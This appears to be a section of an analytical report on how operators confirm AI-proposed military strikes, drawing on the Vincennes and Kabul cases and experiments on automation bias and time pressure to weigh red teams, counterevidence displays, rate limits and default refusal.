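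Navy trainers also tried to teach the habit without a display. In one exercise, an instructor told officers that an infallible crystal ball had shown their conclusion to be wrong, and asked them to explain the evidence some other way. Once they had, the instructor said the crystal ball had shown that explanation to be wrong too, and asked for another. The officers were taught to look for other explanations only when delay was safe, a mistake would have serious consequences and the case was unusual. Otherwise, they were to act at once. The last condition is a problem for strike confirmation, because an operator affected by confirmation bias is likely to think the case is ordinary.

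### Eight hours in Kabul

The crew of the Vincennes had only minutes to decide, but the team behind the Kabul strike of 29 August 2021 had about eight hours and still made the wrong decision. According to CBS News, officials were acting on intelligence that someone planned to attack with a Toyota Corolla, and as they followed one, they came to see everything its driver did as sinister. The strike killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an aid organisation, and nine other people. Seven of the ten were children, going by the victims' ages published by CIVIC, a group that campaigns to protect civilians in war.

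The extra time may have made things worse. Reporters from The New York Times later concluded that the containers Ahmadi had loaded into the car held water. A man taking water home is about as likely to load containers into a car as a man building a bomb, so seeing Ahmadi do it should barely have changed the odds that he was a bomber. But a team that only asks whether each event fits a bomber can see many such events in eight hours and grow more confident after each one.

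Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reported that he found no breach of the law and attributed the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". His full report is classified, so outsiders can't judge how much the bias contributed. Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reported that the footage showed evidence of a child two minutes before the launch. Said pointed out that he'd had weeks to study data that the strike team had to absorb in hours. Knowing the outcome also makes the child much easier to spot.

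Said recommended a red team in the strike cell, whose job is to challenge the others' reading of events. In Air Force Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike*, he imagined a red-team member telling the others that the activity on the screen might be nefarious but "could also be very benign". A red-team member has to give the innocent explanation whether or not they believe it, whereas a second approver who has read the same intelligence report may just agree.

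That last feature is also the idea's weakness. In a 2001 experiment, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared groups in which someone played devil's advocate with groups in which someone really disagreed. The real dissenter prompted more and better thinking, probably because people discount objections from someone who is only doing a job. This was a laboratory discussion, so the finding may not carry over to officers who respect the role. Still, it suggests giving the red team its own facts to find out, such as who owns the car and where its driver works, to support its objections. A red-team member who has only the video the rest of the team has can add little beyond the familiar objection that what it shows might be innocent.

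The red team also needs to be able to delay the strike. If the commander can hear the objection and proceed ten seconds later, the main effect may be a record that somebody objected. At a minimum, the commander should have to state which observation rules out the innocent explanation.

### From recommendation to policy, and partly back

In August 2022 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin issued the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which went well beyond the Kabul findings. It called for red teams in targeting and for systematic measures against mistaken identification, including measures against confirmation bias. It also set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to advise and train commands. The Defense Department followed the plan with an instruction in December 2023.

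In March 2025 American news organisations reported that the Pentagon, now under Pete Hegseth, was moving to close the center and the office responsible for the policy. Congress had written the center into law, so the department could not lawfully abolish it on its own, but that did not guarantee a sceptical officer in every strike cell. By the 2026 war with Iran, the effort had probably lost many of the people meant to carry it out, and outsiders cannot easily tell how many strike cells still had anyone in the role.

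A red team might have helped in the Minab case. With the time and access to question the analysts who had noticed the changes at the site, it could have found the strongest evidence against the strike. Central Command's wider use of AI to verify intelligence may turn up such evidence more often, but it does not by itself give anyone the job of using that evidence to argue against a strike.

### Reflection machines and defeaters

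Jovchevski and colleagues discuss two ways to build the objector into the software. A reflection machine prompts the operator with questions about the decision, such as why the system made this recommendation, what else could explain the picture, or what the operator has not considered. For a strike, one question could be, "What has this man done in the last minute that a wounded man could not do?"

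A defeater is a fact that undermines a conclusion, and it comes in two kinds. An undercutting defeater, such as "the classifier performs poorly on thermal images at this range", weakens the support for the recommendation without supporting another answer. A rebutting defeater, such as "the rifle has been on the ground for 40 seconds", supports an incompatible answer. Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters for countering automation bias, because these put the contradictory evidence itself on the screen.

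They are probably right where such evidence exists. A rebutting defeater gives the operator something to look at, while an undercutting defeater, like a low confidence score, leaves them with the same picture. But a rebutting defeater can also be wrong, so the software should link it to the moment in the video it came from, so that the operator can check whether the object on the ground is the rifle.

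*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* is a work of philosophy and includes no experiment. The early work on reflection machines for doctors and lawyers consisted mainly of argument and a prototype. No one appears to have tested either design with people confirming strikes, so the evidence has to come from studies of similar ideas in other tasks.

### What happened with volunteers

Questions can help people spot errors better than statements can. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry et al., 2023), 204 people judged whether short arguments on divisive topics were logically sound. They received either an AI explanation of why an argument did or did not hold, the same explanation turned into a question, or no help. People caught more of the flawed arguments with the questions than with the explanations or no help. However, the AI was always right, so every question pointed towards the correct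 answer. A reflection machine attached to a mistaken targeting system may ask about the wrong thing.

Partial explanations use a similar idea. The software shows some of the steps behind its recommendation and leaves the person to work out the rest. In 2025, de Jong and colleagues tested this on more than 200 people who had to find the shortest path through a network with an AI's help. Participants followed fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with a full one. This fits the maze experiments, in which people caught errors when checking was easy, except that here the design leaves some of the checking to the person. Anyone can check a path by adding up its length. But if a strike screen outlined a man's hands and left the operator to decide what he was holding, the operator would have to look and might still not be able to tell.

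Full explanations have a poor record by comparison. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Vered and colleagues in which explanations did not reliably stop people from accepting wrong suggestions, and sometimes led them to accept more of them. A fluent explanation for attacking gives the operator one more item that appears to support the strike.

The clearest test of AI-generated counterarguments comes from fact-checking. Si and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked online workers whether claims were true. Some workers saw a language model's explanation of its verdict, and others saw its best case for each side. When the one-sided explanation was wrong, workers who saw it were right about a third of the time, while those who saw both sides were right a little over half the time. But when the one-sided explanation was correct, seeing both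 sides lowered accuracy from nearly nine in ten to under three quarters.

With those figures, two-sided arguments would improve overall accuracy only if the machine were wrong in more than roughly two cases out of five, and few armies would field such a machine. The calculation treats all errors as equal, and a commander who thinks a false approval much worse than a false refusal might accept the trade anyway. Even so, the loss of accuracy is large. It occurs because language models can write a persuasive case for either side of nearly anything, so an operator who reads two good arguments may end up less sure without being better informed.

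In the same study, workers who read passages from an encyclopedia did about as well overall as those who read the model's explanations, and they were not misled in the same way when the model was wrong. Two-sided arguments did not clearly beat the passages either. For a strike operator, the equivalent of the passages is the original video, such as a clip of the man putting the rifle down, rather than a paragraph about it. The passages took people considerably longer to read, but a four-second clip need not take long to watch.

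Another experiment used an AI as the red team. Chiang and colleagues (2024) gave small groups a machine's recommendation and added a language model that argued against either the recommendation or the group's majority view. They found some evidence that groups used the recommendation more appropriately when the model argued against it. The groups didn't report a much heavier workload. The participants were volunteers with time to talk, so the result applies more to planning a strike than to the final confirmation.

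### When the column is empty

The obvious objection is that software that has misread an image may be unable to flag what it missed. If it had correctly identified the white cloth, it would probably not have proposed the attack. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that a reflection machine states no facts, so it has less opportunity to mislead. That is a fair defence of open questions but not of defeaters, and even a question steers attention. If the software asks about the man's rifle, the operator may spend the next five seconds looking at the rifle and miss the cloth.

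Contrary evidence is more likely to surface if it comes from a source other than the classifier that proposed the strike, such as public maps, a second detector trained only on signs of surrender, or earlier video in which the same man carried a stretcher. These sources also have gaps, so an empty "against" column doesn't show that nothing is wrong, but an operator can easily read it that way. The clinicians who read a withheld score as a sign of health made much the same mistake. To help prevent this, the column should list anything the software did not check.

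In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, the careful operator stopped attacks on 30 of the 50 protected people and approved attacks on 20. Suppose a list of contrary evidence leads the operator to stop 6 of those 20 attacks, but an empty list reassures them into approving 3 of the 30 they would have stopped alone. False approvals then fall from 20 to 17. If the list also raises enough small doubts to make the operator refuse another 3% of the lawful targets they would have approved, false refusals rise from 48 to about 75. With these invented figures, d′ falls from 1.9 to 1.8. The list would have saved three people only by making the operator more cautious, and the operator could have become that cautious without it.

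The objections can also become routine. Software that must always produce one will produce weak ones, such as "this person may be a civilian", and by the hundredth case the operator will skip the column. Developers might not mind, since a product that keeps stopping strikes may be hard to sell. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that any compulsory reflection can become a formality. They propose having the machine require specific replies and vary its follow-up questions. That could help for a while, though they also warn that a person and a language model may adapt to each other until the exchange becomes superficial.

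A more practical way to filter objections is to measure how often each one appears for test targets. If an objection such as "possible civilian" appears for 90% of protected people and 90% of lawful targets, it does not help tell them apart, and the designers should remove it. If "weapon on the ground" appears for 30% of protected people and 2% of lawful targets, it makes the odds that the person is protected 15 times higher and should go at the top of the screen. Many cases would then have no objections, which is better than a full column of objections that nobody reads.

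At about four words a second, a 60-word list also takes fifteen seconds to read, about half the time an operator with a busy queue has for each case. The Navy's officers rated the text-heavy parts of their display as harder to use than the graphic ones. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that reflection machines do not suit decisions that people must make within seconds, and point to earlier stages of an operation, when there is time to question assumptions. A red team could use that time to find out who owns a car or whether a building is still a barracks. It could not find out that early that the man has just dropped his rifle, so the final screen still needs room for one fact against the strike, preferably shown as a picture.

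## What combat time pressure does to these measures

An evidence list, a checklist and a second opinion all take time. An operator in combat may have hours, minutes or only a few seconds, so a measure that suits one attack can be useless in another. Commanders can also cause time pressure by sending operators more proposals than they can review.

### Hours, minutes or seconds

| Setting | Time to decide | Measures that fit |
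|---|---|---|
| Planned attack, such as a strike on a commander whose house analysts have watched for days | Hours or more | Two independent reviewers, a red team, comparison with other records, the full checklist, a last look before release |
| Fleeting target, such as a fighter crossing open ground | Minutes | Judging before seeing the label, a short dwell time, the checklist, one fact against the strike, a second operator if one is free |
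| Immediate self-defence, such as a man firing at a patrol | Seconds | Limits set in advance, a live picture, a control that stops the attack |

A planned attack leaves time for every measure, but the early work can go out of date. The targeted man may have been captured since the review, or his family may have come home, so someone has to check the house again shortly before the weapon is released.

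In immediate self-defence, the operator has no time to read five questions. A man is not protected as hors de combat while he is firing, so the operator mainly needs to know whether this is the man who is firing. Summers notes that automated air defences already complete engagements without human intervention, within narrow limits that a person sets beforehand. That works for incoming missiles because few harmless objects fly like them, but speed and shape don't distinguish a fighter from a civilian.

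The time available should determine which measures apply, whatever the attack is called. The US military described the 2021 Kabul strike as self-defence, although it followed hours of surveillance.

The source of the time shortage also matters. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, distinguish inherent from induced shortages. An inherent shortage is one that no change of procedure can remove, such as the 30 minutes or less that a nuclear missile usually takes to arrive. Their example of an induced shortage is Gaza, where an anonymous Israeli source said that automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and that staff felt judged by how many targets they produced. These allegations are hard to verify, but the distinction is useful. An operator who has two minutes before a fighter goes out of sight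 has to work within that limit, but if nine other cases are waiting, someone chose that workload and can change it.

### A time budget for forty proposals an hour

Suppose an operator needs two minutes to review the video, answer the checklist and consider the evidence against the strike, and two people do this separately for every proposal. Forty proposals an hour then require:

40 proposals × 2 people × 2 minutes = 160 person-minutes

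Three people have 180 minutes an hour between them, so they could just cover the work, but each would have less than seven minutes an hour left for radio calls, handovers and rest. Research on people who supervise several unmanned vehicles or missiles suggests that performance drops once they are busy more than about 70% of the time. At 70%, each person can give 42 minutes an hour, so the unit needs four people.

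A unit with only two people has 84 minutes of review time an hour at the same workload. Either the rate must fall to 21 proposals an hour, or each person's review must shrink to about 63 seconds. If the commander orders neither, operators will probably shorten their reviews anyway to keep up.

The hourly average also hides bursts. If ten proposals arrive at once, four people working in two pairs take ten minutes to clear them. A target that stays visible for five minutes may be gone before anyone has looked at it.

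The busy queue in the earlier example, with five hundred proposals in a four-hour shift, would need twelve people. That is a lot for a small unit, but a small part of the staff that software such as Maven can save a large headquarters.

### How people use advice when they are rushed

Rushed people might rely on a machine because they have no time to check it, or ignore it because they have no time to take in its advice. Experiments have found both, and the timing of the advice seems to matter.

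Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, had people screen X-ray images of luggage in 4.5 or 9 seconds, some of them with an automated aid. When the aid gave its advice before people inspected the image, the shorter limit hurt performance with or without the aid. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter limit hurt only the people who had no aid. This gives limited support to deciding first, because advice that is usually right can correct rushed mistakes, and the result doesn't show that people caught more of the aid's own mistakes. In both experiments, people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

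Rushed people also search less. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave participants five or ten seconds per image and made them uncover it with the mouse, which showed how much they had inspected. With five seconds, participants detected threats less well and uncovered less of the threat-free images. An operator who stops early because nothing looks wrong risks an omission error, such as missing the white cloth at the edge of the picture.

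*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed comparison of advice given before and after a first answer. Online workers followed logical rules to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either without a timer or with one showing a recommended time of about a minute per puzzle.

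| | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| **Matched the AI when it was wrong or second-best** | | |
| Advice shown at once | 41% | 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 36% | 44% |
| **Seconds per puzzle** | | |
| Advice shown at once | 76 | 41 |
| Advice after a first answer | 79 | 55 |
| **Average score** | | |
| No advice | 66% | 51% |
| Advice shown at once | 77% | 74% |
| Advice after a first answer | 79% | 76% |

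The two ways of giving advice performed about equally without a timer, but with one, showing advice at once saved 14 seconds per puzzle at almost the same score. Swaroop and colleagues conclude that immediate advice offers the better balance of speed and accuracy under time pressure. The conclusion for strike confirmation should probably be the reverse, because the people who got advice at once also followed many more poor recommendations, and the operator is there to stop those.

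Some people followed the AI much more than others, and those who did so in the first half of the session usually continued in the second. On hard puzzles under time pressure, answering before seeing the AI's advice raised these heavy followers' score from 55% to 70%, while the rest gained little accuracy and took longer. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. If the result holds, a unit could use test targets to find the operators who most need to decide before seeing the AI's advice.

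An earlier experiment in the same paper, with 159 people, alternated five-minute shifts with and without timers. People who had worked with a timer kept working fast without one. An operator might likewise keep working at the pace of a firefight after it ends, when there is time for a full review.

Time pressure can also make people rely on the machine less. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) separated the time people had to study a problem from the time they had to make a final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. People followed the AI more when they had longer for the final decision, and otherwise tended to keep their first answers, apparently because changing one's mind takes time. The effect of study time depended on the task. In a strike, rushing the final decision would help if the operator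 had correctly judged a man to be protected, but not if the machine had just found a white flag that the operator had missed.

### Recent work on faces and tumours

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 online participants pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants decided whether each pair showed the same person, saw the answer of a system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then answered again without seeing the faces.

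Participants changed their answer in 17.7% of the two-second trials and 14.8% of the ten-second ones. Much of that was reasonable, because their rushed first answers were worse and the system was usually right. When the system was wrong, its advice lowered their accuracy from that of their first answers by 44% in the two-second trials and 31% in the ten-second ones. The difference between the two speeds was not statistically significant, but each participant saw only two errors at each speed, so a real effect could easily have gone undetected. People who called their first answer a guess switched to a wrong one 33% of the time, compared with 7% for those who felt sure.

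The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* are closer to trained operators. The 28 participants, most with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI. A ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its figure, their reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. They replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one in about 7% of cases, with or without the countdown. In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but each average comes from only 19 cases. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

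Time pressure can even improve results when the machine is better than the person. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier work by Rice and Keller (2009), in which people with plenty of time often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure they complied with it and did as well or better. But with a highly reliable machine, confirmation matters only when the machine is wrong, and an operator who matches its performance by agreeing with it offers no protection in those cases. These results are therefore a poor reason for commanders to keep operators busy.

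### Belgian cadets at a simulated drone console

*Fire! Do Not Fire!*, a pilot study by a Belgian research group (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023), tested 31 military cadets on decisions to attack. The cadets looked at a grid showing friendly troops and sometimes an enemy. In the hard cases, attacking might kill 10, 20 or 30 friendly soldiers, while holding fire would let the enemy kill five. The cadets had up to 15 seconds to decide, and worked with basic visual help, a risk scale, or a recommendation to attack or hold.

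Cadets attacked in 54% of the hard cases. The type of help did not significantly change that share, but it did affect which attacks they chose. Choices that minimised expected losses were more common with the recommendation (96%) than with the risk scale (93%), though not significantly more common than with basic help (94%). The recommendation always followed the calculation of expected losses, so the study could not show whether cadets would reject bad advice. On a scale from −100 to 100, cadets rated their feeling of responsibility at an average of 84 with basic help and 59 with the recommendation.

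Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, tested 36 cadets and officers with time limits of 15 and 4 seconds. This time the scenarios included civilians and infrastructure. Participants attacked in 96% of the cases where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it was clearly wrong and 60% of the difficult ones. They reported no significant effect of the time limit or the AI on these rates. Feelings of responsibility fell slightly, from 73 to 71 with the shorter limit and from 75 to 69 with the AI.

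Like an approval rate, an attack rate can stay the same while people choose worse targets, so an unchanged rate does not show that four seconds is enough. The paper also does not report how often the AI was wrong or how often participants followed it when it was. Without those figures, the lower responsibility ratings are weak evidence for the link the paper suggests between time pressure and overreliance, since somebody can feel slightly less responsible and still check the picture.

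### Police and soldiers under threat and fatigue

Fear of being shot is a stronger pressure than a countdown. Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans tested 36 police officers in 2012 with videos of suspects who either drew a gun and fired or had no gun and surrendered. The officers shot more often at surrendering suspects in the half of the test where a device could shoot small plastic bullets back at them.

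The anxious officers' eye movements hardly changed, so the researchers concluded that they acted on what they expected to see. This is a problem for interface design because making an operator mark a man's hands ensures that the operator looks at them, but these officers seem to have looked in the right places and still fired. The effect may be weaker for a remote drone operator, who is not under fire, although soldiers who are may be on the radio asking for the strike.

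Time pressure may also make people rely more on simple reflexes. Sharma and Seger (2026), in *Time Pressure Increases Reliance on Pavlovian Bias during Decision-Making*, tested 98 people who had to learn when to respond and when to hold back. With less time, they relied more on Pavlovian biases, even when these led to wrong choices. These biases are built-in tendencies to act when a reward is possible and to hold back when punishment threatens.

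Mental fatigue can impair soldiers' decisions about whether to shoot without affecting their aim, so a commander who judges fitness for duty by marksmanship can miss it. In a 2017 live-fire study by Head and colleagues, twenty trained infantry soldiers shot as accurately after a mentally tiring task as after an easy one, but the share of their decisions that were wrong rose from about a third to about half.

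Tired people do not always trust machines more, however. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had people manage faults in a simulated control room, once during the day and once at night after more than 20 hours awake. When tired, the participants checked the aid more carefully but did worse on a secondary task. They could let that task slip because it mattered less, but when a strike operator spends longer on each case, the queue grows.

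### From the laboratory to combat

Most of the people in the experiments on machine advice were students or online workers, and their mistakes, such as choosing the wrong medicine for an imaginary alien, harmed no one. Real stakes could make operators more careful, but could also make them more willing to approve a strike, for fear of sparing a fighter who goes on to kill someone.

The AIs in these experiments also made many more mistakes than a good targeting system might. The alien-medicine AI gave the best answer only 60% of the time, and the pathologists' AI made substantial errors on about half of the images. Participants could learn within minutes that the advice was unreliable. An operator might go a whole shift without noticing an error, so the experiments may well understate how much a rushed operator would trust the machine, though we can't tell from them by how much.

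The sessions also lasted only twenty minutes, which is long enough to learn a task but not to become bored with it. A countdown imitates only part of a busy shift, and *Stuck on Suggestions* acknowledges that pressure in real pathology comes from the number of cases waiting.

The studies used X-rays and logic puzzles, so no enemy was trying to fool the participants either. Fighters can fake surrender, hide among civilians or put out decoys that fill the queue with proposals. They can also adapt to whatever procedure the operators use.

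Trained personnel may well do better than these volunteers. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than civilians did, and the more experienced pathologists gave the AI less weight. In a 2007 study by Correll and colleagues, police officers were better than civilians at telling armed from unarmed men in a fast video game, and less inclined to shoot. Wood and Rebera (2026) offer a reason in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. They treat judgment as a limited resource that fatigue and overload drain, and argue that a veteran commander uses less of it on a decision that would exhaust a novice.

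That is plausible, but their paper is a philosophical argument with no measurements. Experience also helps most when people learn from their mistakes, and strike operators seldom find out about theirs. Hua and colleagues note that professionals experienced in matching faces often do no better than people who have never done it, although specially trained examiners do better. The officers who shot surrendering suspects were also professionals. Training probably lowers the error rate at any given speed, but that doesn't mean it cancels the effect of rushing.

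### Limiting the rate of proposals

If an operator cannot think well in four seconds, most of the thinking has to happen at another time. The simplest way to protect that time is to limit how many proposals reach the operators. The limit follows from the time budget:

proposals per hour = (staff × 60 × 0.7) ÷ (people per case × minutes per case)

Four people who review in pairs and spend two minutes on each proposal can handle 42 proposals an hour. If one falls ill, the limit drops to about 31, and the software should apply the lower limit without waiting for a commander to ask.

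Commanders should decide in advance which proposals get priority, such as those involving threats to friendly troops, because ranking them by the machine's confidence would favour its most confident mistakes. Proposals that are not selected should expire, because acting on old pictures would be dangerous. The enemy could also use up the limit with decoys, so a unit may need to reserve some capacity for emergencies and have someone outside the unit check how often it uses that reserve.

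The experiments on time pressure support a rate limit only indirectly, because they varied the seconds per case, not the cases per hour. Air traffic control shows that such limits can work. European flow managers hold aircraft on the ground when a sector would otherwise have more traffic than its controllers can handle. But delaying a strike, unlike holding an airliner at the gate, may let a fleeting target escape. Commanders who bought the software to increase the number of strikes will be the first to notice this military disadvantage.

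### Refusing when time runs out

Under default refusal, the attack does not happen unless the operator approves it in time. This is what confirmation means, but a system under pressure could easily do the opposite and attack unless the operator objects, which turns confirmation into a veto. People often leave defaults alone, as the organ-donation experiment showed, so the choice of default matters most when operators are overloaded.

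Refusing by default when time runs out increases false refusals. Suppose the careful operator from the earlier example of 1,000 proposals runs out of time on 10% of the attacks they would have approved, regardless of who is in the picture. The default then stops 2 of the 20 false approvals but also 90 lawful attacks. False refusals rise from 48 to 138, and d′ falls from 1.9 to about 1.4.

Time-outs should be more useful than that, because people take longer over difficult cases. In the Belgian pilot study, cadets took an average of 4.6 seconds on the hard cases and 2.3 on the clear attacks. If doubtful proposals expire more often than clear ones, the default will stop a larger share of the wrongful attacks. A unit can check this with test targets.

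A visible countdown could undo some of the benefit. The pathologists relied more on the AI when a countdown was running, and operators may approve in the last second to avoid losing a target. The software could show that a proposal is still open without counting down the seconds, and let the operator ask for a fresh look after it expires. It should not propose the same target again with the same picture, since an operator who has let a proposal lapse three times may approve it the fourth time to stop it from reappearing.

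In immediate self-defence, refusal by default can lead to the deaths of the people under attack. Limits set in advance are a better answer to rockets and shells. When the attacker is a person, the soldiers on the spot can usually see more than a remote operator and can already defend themselves without using the confirmation screen.

### Reviewing early and checking late

Much of a two-minute review concerns things that change slowly, such as who owns a building, where the nearest clinic is, or what farmers in the district carry. Reviewers can settle these hours ahead and leave the operator to check the person's hands, injuries and surroundings. If 90 of the 120 seconds move to the earlier stage, forty proposals an hour take 40 person-minutes under time pressure, down from 160. The earlier stage still needs staff for the other 120 person-minutes, and some of their work will be wasted on targets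 that never appear.

The late check is still needed, because a person can surrender after the early approval. It should come as close to release as possible, and someone should keep watching while the weapon can still be diverted. For a fleeting target, the early work can cover only the area and the rules, because nobody yet knows who will appear.

The Navy's display test gives some indirect support to this division, since prepared information helped crews recognise important aircraft sooner. The main argument against early review is that it creates an expectation, as in the Vincennes and Kabul cases. It may therefore help if someone who did not do the early review makes the final check, and sees the live picture before the earlier conclusion.

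The picture should also appear without the machine's markings at first. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025), 32 people chose targets in time-critical tasks. They over-relied on the AI more when its advice was overlaid on the scene than when it appeared on a flat map. A box around a man labeled "armed combatant" is that kind of overlay.

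### Rehearsing the final seconds

Rehearsal can speed up some responses, such as moving the camera when a hand is hidden or refusing when the picture freezes. Training may also help people hold back. In 2015, Biggs, Cain and Mitroff found that volunteers who practised stopping a response they had already begun shot fewer civilians in a simulation.

Practice has done less to reduce the effect of fear on decisions. In a follow-up study by Nieuwenhuys and colleagues, 57 police officers practised shooting decisions over several weeks. The officers were less anxious afterwards, but the threat of being hit still made them shoot more people who had no gun, whichever kind of practice they had done.

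Operators should therefore rehearse with the real screen, at the real pace, with surrendering and wounded people among the test targets and someone on the radio demanding the strike. They also need to practice slowing down again, because the workers in the alien experiment kept rushing after the timer was gone. The unit should then test them under the same pressure, because a test in a quiet room would not have revealed the problem those police officers still had.
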